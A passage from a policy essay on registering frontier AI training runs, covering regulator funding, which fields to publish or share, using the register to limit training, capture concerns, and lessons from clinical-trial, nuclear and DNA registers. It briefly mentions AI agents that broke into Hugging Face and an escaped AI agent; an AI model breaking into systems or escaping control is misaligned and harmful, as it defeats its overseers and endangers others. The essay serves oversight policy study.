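How the department divides the costs greatly affects what each company pays. Suppose DIGIT costs $10 million a year and covers five companies with combined revenue of $100 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each, or 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If companies paid in proportion to revenue, that company would pay only $50,000, but a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $5 million, half of DIGIT's budget.

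Critics of industry funding worry that an office which gets half its money from one company may start to treat that company as a client. The company could also threaten to leave New York. If it left, the other companies' charges would double, and they would probably demand a smaller office.

The reply is that a compulsory levy secures DIGIT's budget, because a company cannot withhold money when it dislikes the office's decisions. A regulator funded by general taxes has to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year, and a legislature friendly to the industry can underfund it without repealing any law. New York's legislature probably still has to authorise DIGIT's spending, but cutting that spending would save taxpayers nothing.

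The reply seems stronger, provided the companies have no say in the size of the levy. METR's reliance on developers for access threatens its independence more than a compulsory levy would. Most capture in a small field probably happens through jobs and shared assumptions, which public funding does not address.

The fee developers pay should not depend on how many runs they register. When the Forensic Science Service charged police forces for each sample, the forces took far fewer samples than the law allowed. A fee for each run would similarly give developers a reason to combine several runs into one entry or leave out smaller ones.

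### What should be public, and what should be shared?

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Section 1422 does not exempt the registration statements. If DIGIT added compute figures to the statement, a competitor could request them, and the developer would probably have to rely on the general exception for trade secrets. Legislators should decide whether each field is open to such requests before anyone files.

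| Field | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and registration status | the public | customers can check that a supplier has registered |
| Number of runs per year and audit verdicts | the public | people can judge whether the register works |
| Total compute of a run | the regulator, then the public a year after the run ends | it reveals much less by then |
| Planned dates, parameters and training tokens | the regulator and its auditors | these reveal a company's products and methods |
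| Data-centre locations and security measures | a few named staff | these would help thieves and saboteurs |
| Incident reports | the regulator and other governments at risk, with a public summary | other companies' models may have the same fault |

The one-year delay is a compromise. If the compute behind frontier systems keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs will be about four times as big after a year, and competitors will learn little about a company's plans from a year-old total. Researchers could still use it to study how compute relates to a model's abilities.

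A register could copy New York's sensible rule on redactions. According to the New York State Senate, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An official can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

Sharing between governments is harder. Section 1422 lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to other governments at its discretion, so Narayan's proposal to share them through a platform that financial regulators already use would not need new legislation. Narayan proposes this mainly because some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. If only one government hears about such a model, the others may have no way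 to learn of it.

An existing platform would save time, and DIGIT belongs to a department that regulates finance. But the platform would not solve every legal problem. New York's exemption protects a report from requests under New York law, but not from requests under another state's public records law. States would need matching exemptions or an agreement that the receiving state returns the report without keeping a copy.

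Governments can also reduce paperwork by accepting each other's forms. The laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In New York, a company that reports incidents under such a standard must send DIGIT a copy at the same time. A national register could similarly use one form and send each state only the fields it needs.

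A complete register would be an attractive target for spies, because it would list the largest planned runs, where they will take place and how the companies protect them. Copying it to every state would make this worse. Suppose each copy had a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. With 20 copies, the chance of at least one breach would be:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Keeping the register in one store is safer than keeping it in 20, although a single breach would still expose everything in it. For most purposes, other governments need only a yes-or-no search, like the one European police use for DNA, rather than a copy. The register's operator could store the locations in a separate system, so that someone who stole the compute figures would not also learn which buildings to attack.

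It can make sense to share incident reports much more widely than compute figures. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, according to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A government might sensibly warn a rival about an escaped AI agent that threatens both countries, but it would be very unlikely to give that rival a schedule of its companies' next training runs.

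### From informing to limiting

A register set up to inform the government could come to be used to limit how much computing power companies use. DIGIT can already widen what companies report without a new law, because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), section 1429 of the same code, lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section does not let DIGIT restrict training, but RAISE Act 2.0 would. California's Becker bill would cap the computing power that some companies devote to self-improving AI, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend dangerous development.

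Supporters of limits can argue that this is a register's proper purpose, since a government gains little from knowing about a dangerous run it can do nothing about. They can also argue that legislators should create the power to stop a run before an emergency, because otherwise the run will be over before they vote. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the big AI companies' code.

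Amodei's legislative plan, published on 30 November as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier of AI". The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days by law before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He opposes stopping or pausing development altogether, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great.

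A wait like this would be hard to enforce without a register, because officials would need a reliable starting date. Suppose the wait lasts 60 days from the end of training. A company that finishes a run on 1 March could use the model for research from 30 April. If it falsely recorded that the run had ended on 1 January, it could start using the model almost at once.

The best argument against using the register to limit training is that it would give companies a strong reason to lie. A company gains almost nothing from a false date if the register is purely informational, but it gains much more if the date decides when its next project can begin.

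The size of the penalty shows how much changes. A company that cares only about money will be honest if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what it gains by lying. Assume it has a 10% chance of getting caught:

- Hiding a run to avoid $20,000 of paperwork: the penalty must exceed $20,000 ÷ 0.1 = $200,000.
- Hiding a run to avoid a delay worth $500 million: the penalty must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.1 = $5 billion.

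New York's highest penalty for a first violation, $1 million, would be more than enough to deter companies from skipping the paperwork but far too small to deter them from evading a delay. Companies also care about their reputations, and executives may fear prosecution, so the fines needed would be lower than calculated. But few legislatures would approve a $5 billion fine for a false date. Raising the chance of detection is more realistic. If cloud providers' records raised it to 50%, the necessary fine would fall to $1 billion.

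Companies might also become wary before any limit exists. In July, Governor Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centres in New York, and she has said the state could look into an AI "kill switch". A developer that has to report its clusters to such a state may reasonably wonder how officials will use the list.

Tax offices manage a similar problem. People have an incentive to understate their income, but most wage earners report it accurately because their employers report it too. A register could support limits once providers, chip sellers and auditors supplied enough evidence to check the entries. Until then, limits would mostly penalise the companies that filed honestly.

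The law should from the start include any power to limit training, in a separate section, but delay its use until independent records are available. A narrow exception for an imminent catastrophe makes sense, since no government would ignore what it knew in that situation. An official outside the register should decide on a limit and publish the reasons. Including the power from the start would be more honest than promising companies that their filings are only for information and then changing the law, as Parliament did with the DNA of people whom courts had cleared.

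### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation to suit itself. The plan was part of a wider appeal for strict limits, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules that "cement their market position and block new competitors". Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

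Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps slow only Anthropic, so they are hard to explain as an attack on competitors, but they are much milder than what it wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

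The charge that the plan would keep competitors out is more convincing against some parts of it than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a much larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. A compulsory wait would also tend to preserve the existing order, because the second-place company could not use its newest model to catch up any sooner than the leader could use its own to pull ahead. A short notice of each run does neither, so it would do little to keep competitors out.

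A company's motives matter less if the company cannot control how officials apply the rules. Anthropic may be sincere, but its proposals may still suit it in ways its staff haven't noticed. Legislators can use its technical advice without giving it a vote on the board, a say over the levy or a choice of auditor.

They may have an opportunity soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, although the White House may resist.

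## Would another kind of register be a better model?

The police collect the contents of the DNA database themselves, whereas developers would have to report their own training runs. Two other kinds of compulsory record also depend on self-reporting. Drug companies and universities register their own clinical trials, and nuclear plant operators declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold.

| | DNA database | US clinical trial register | Nuclear material accounting |
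|---|---|---|---|
| What the record lists | people and crime-scene traces | trials of drugs, vaccines and medical devices | quantities of nuclear material at each site |
| What triggers an entry | an arrest for a recordable offence | enrolling a trial's first participant | holding, receiving or shipping the material |
| Can someone independent check it? | yes, by testing another sample | partly: anyone can see that results are missing, but not easily that they are wrong | yes, by counting, weighing and sampling |
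| What happens if someone doesn't file | the police take the sample anyway | the regulator can impose fines, but never has | inspectors report the gap, and the dispute can reach the UN Security Council |

### Registering a clinical trial

A clinical trial resembles a training run in that an organisation plans it, spends heavily on it and may prefer not to discuss it if it goes badly. The US Food and Drug Administration points out that companies often fail to disclose negative results, so the public record over-represents successes.

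A 2007 US law requires whoever is responsible for a clinical trial, usually its sponsor, to register it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must then post a summary of the results within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The law covers most trials of products that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest safety trials or small feasibility studies of devices. The website listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and the law did not apply to most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

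Because sponsors file twice, anyone can see when the second filing is missing. A register of training runs could work the same way, with a notice at the start and a report of the actual compute at the end. It could not copy the 21-day deadline, because a large training run can be over within a week, while trials often take years.

Medical journals added another incentive to register. Since 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. The rule resembles the plan to bar unregistered AI models from the market, and its results have been mixed. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials from 2014 to 2017 and found that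 researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. The rule also doesn't affect researchers who don't want to publish, just as a market ban would not affect a company that trained a model only for its own use.

### A duty without fines

For ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. New rules settled most of these disagreements in January 2017, and the first trials under them had to report a year later. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, The Lancet, 2020) used a copy of the whole register downloaded in September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

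Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors, and organisations with many trials did much better than those with few. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since most frontier developers are large companies with legal departments. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time, which suggests that a register should check government training runs as strictly as private ones.

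Reporting has improved since then, but slowly. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article by TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial data, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. Sponsors have therefore reported results for roughly 70% to 79% of the trials due, compared with 64% in 2019, although the counts may not use exactly the same definition of "due". These figures include late reports. In the EU, sponsors post only 48% of results by the legal deadline, according to *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026).

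American law allows large fines for late reporting, but the FDA has never imposed one. By the time of the Lancet study, it could fine a sponsor up to $12,103 for each day a trial's results were overdue, or about $4.4 million a year. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. By April 2026 the FDA had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

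The wording of the law is partly to blame. TranspariMED says that FDA staff have to dig through each trial's files to work out whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the agency tried a less laborious approach, sending automated reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects the reminders to bring in hundreds of missing results. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, the agency's list of formal notices, gives some support for a firmer approach, since it records a response letter in six of the eight cases.

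The maximum fine is large and the public can see which sponsors are late, but sponsors have little to fear while the regulator doesn't impose the fine. New York's $1,000 a day would deter a developer more than the FDA's $12,103 if the state always charged it. A register of training runs could make late fees automatic, which would be much easier than for trials because the register would have far fewer entries.

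The trial law makes automatic fees practical because it holds sponsors legally responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. A trial therefore counts as late if it is late according to its entry, even if the sponsor only forgot to update a date. Officials could apply the same rule to a developer whose entry gives March as the end of a run and who has filed no final report by June.

DeVito and colleagues also set up a website that names every overdue trial and updates daily, which was possible only because the register is public. A mostly confidential register of training runs would lose this outside pressure. It could keep some of that pressure by publishing whether each developer reported on time, without revealing the reports' contents.

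All the American percentages are shares of registered trials, so they don't show how many trials went unregistered. Counts of late entries on a register of training runs would also miss any runs that went unregistered.

### Balancing the books on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a plant's operator declares with what they measure themselves. The accounts cover one "material balance area" at a time, which is a plant or part of one. The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the equation, which in plain words is:

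material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books say that it should have 210 kg left. At the end of the year, staff measure 209.4 kg:

(200 + 50 − 40) − 209.4 = 0.6 kg

Whether 0.6 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. If the plant stores sealed fuel rods, staff can count them and the difference should be zero. A missing rod means someone made a mistake in the records or took it, and inspectors would want to know which. If the plant processes powders and liquids, the difference will almost never be zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes.

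For powders and liquids, the operator combines the measurement errors in all four quantities. A difference of 0.6 kg is unremarkable if the combined error is typically about 0.5 kg, but chance is a very unlikely explanation if the error is typically 0.1 kg. In the second case, staff would recheck the paperwork, measure again and search the equipment for residue. If the difference remains, the inspectors report it with the limits of accuracy. They don't have to establish who took the material or what for.

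A dishonest operator could hide the loss by declaring a closing stock of 210 kg. So inspectors count containers, weigh some of them and send samples to a laboratory, and they use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. ClinicalTrials.gov has no comparable check, because nobody routinely repeats a trial to see whether the posted results are true.

Even nuclear accounting is difficult at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. The EU allows AI companies a wider margin than that 1%, letting them estimate their training compute to within 30%.

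### Why computing power is harder to account for

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* borrows from nuclear institutions because frontier training, like nuclear technology, depends on scarce, expensive and visible equipment. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

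This argument works well for the chips, which inspectors can count like fuel rods. If a data centre starts with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships 1,000, it should have 24,000. If inspectors find only 23,400, someone has to explain the missing 600. A regulator could use this check to catch smuggling.

Counting chips would not catch an undeclared training run, because all the chips would still be there afterwards. A company cannot store computing power for later, and using it leaves no material to weigh.

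A regulator could instead ask the company to account for its chips' time. Over 30 days, 24,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-days. Suppose the company reports 300,000 chip-days on a registered run, 380,000 on answering users' questions and 40,000 idle:

720,000 − (300,000 + 380,000 + 40,000) = 0

The books balance, but the company may have spent 300,000 of the chip-days it attributes to users on training a secret model. Checking the balance can reveal only time that the company left out, so it would miss time recorded under the wrong heading. With the chips in the earlier examples, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 300,000 chip-days is enough for just over 10^25 FLOP.

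This kind of mislabelling would be much harder for a nuclear operator, because a laboratory can tell enriched uranium from ordinary uranium months later. A chip that has trained a secret model, however, is physically no different from one that has answered questions. Under the proposal to borrow from nuclear institutions, inspectors would check that what they find matches data centres' usage reports, but for past computation they would mostly be comparing one set of records with another.

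The finished model also differs from nuclear material in that it can be copied. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inspector has no loss to measure.

### The registers behind the 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues took separate features from many existing schemes when they designed their registry of AI models:

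| Existing scheme | What they took from it |
|---|---|
| FDA registers of drugs and medical devices | one entry for a family of similar products, and a public number that customers can look up |
| REACH, the EU's register of chemicals | publishing the basics while keeping manufacturing details secret |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | a description of security measures |
| US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins | background checks and records of who has access, for models that could help to make weapons |
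| IAEA's database of nuclear material | secrecy for information that could help an attacker |
| Banks' identity checks and employers' checks on the right to work | a duty on customers to avoid unregistered models |
| Fines by Companies House, the UK's company register | a daily penalty until the company complies |

McKernon and colleagues wanted a government agency to run the registry itself, partly because of what had happened with Boeing. US aviation authorities had let the company certify parts of its own aircraft, and investigators blamed shortcomings in that process for crashes.

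They borrowed less from the inspections that make the pathogen and nuclear registers credible. A developer could mostly satisfy their registry by describing what it had done. The history of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests this would work only if someone followed up on missing and doubtful entries.

### What the DNA database has that the others lack

The trial register has its own legal history. Congress passed the law in 2007, the detailed rules took effect ten years later, and a federal court extended the reporting duty to older trials in February 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. But these changes were all towards more disclosure. Nuclear accounting rests on agreements between governments, which are a poor guide to how a legislature should extend a duty on companies.

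The DNA database has gone through a fuller cycle, in which Parliament widened it in stages, courts examined whether the result was proportionate, and Parliament then cut it back. Someone drafting a register of training runs can look up what each Act added, how ministers defended it and how long it took to undo. They can also read in the judgments which features the judges objected to and why.

The DNA database also offers far more experience of removing entries than ClinicalTrials.gov, because clinical trials should stay on the public record permanently. A register of training runs would hold commercial plans and staff names, some of which should eventually be deleted. The DNA database shows that a legal duty to delete is not enough, since the police and the laboratories failed for years to remove the profiles of cleared people. Counts of its deletions and handling errors are now published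 every year, and the same could be done for a register of training runs from its first year.
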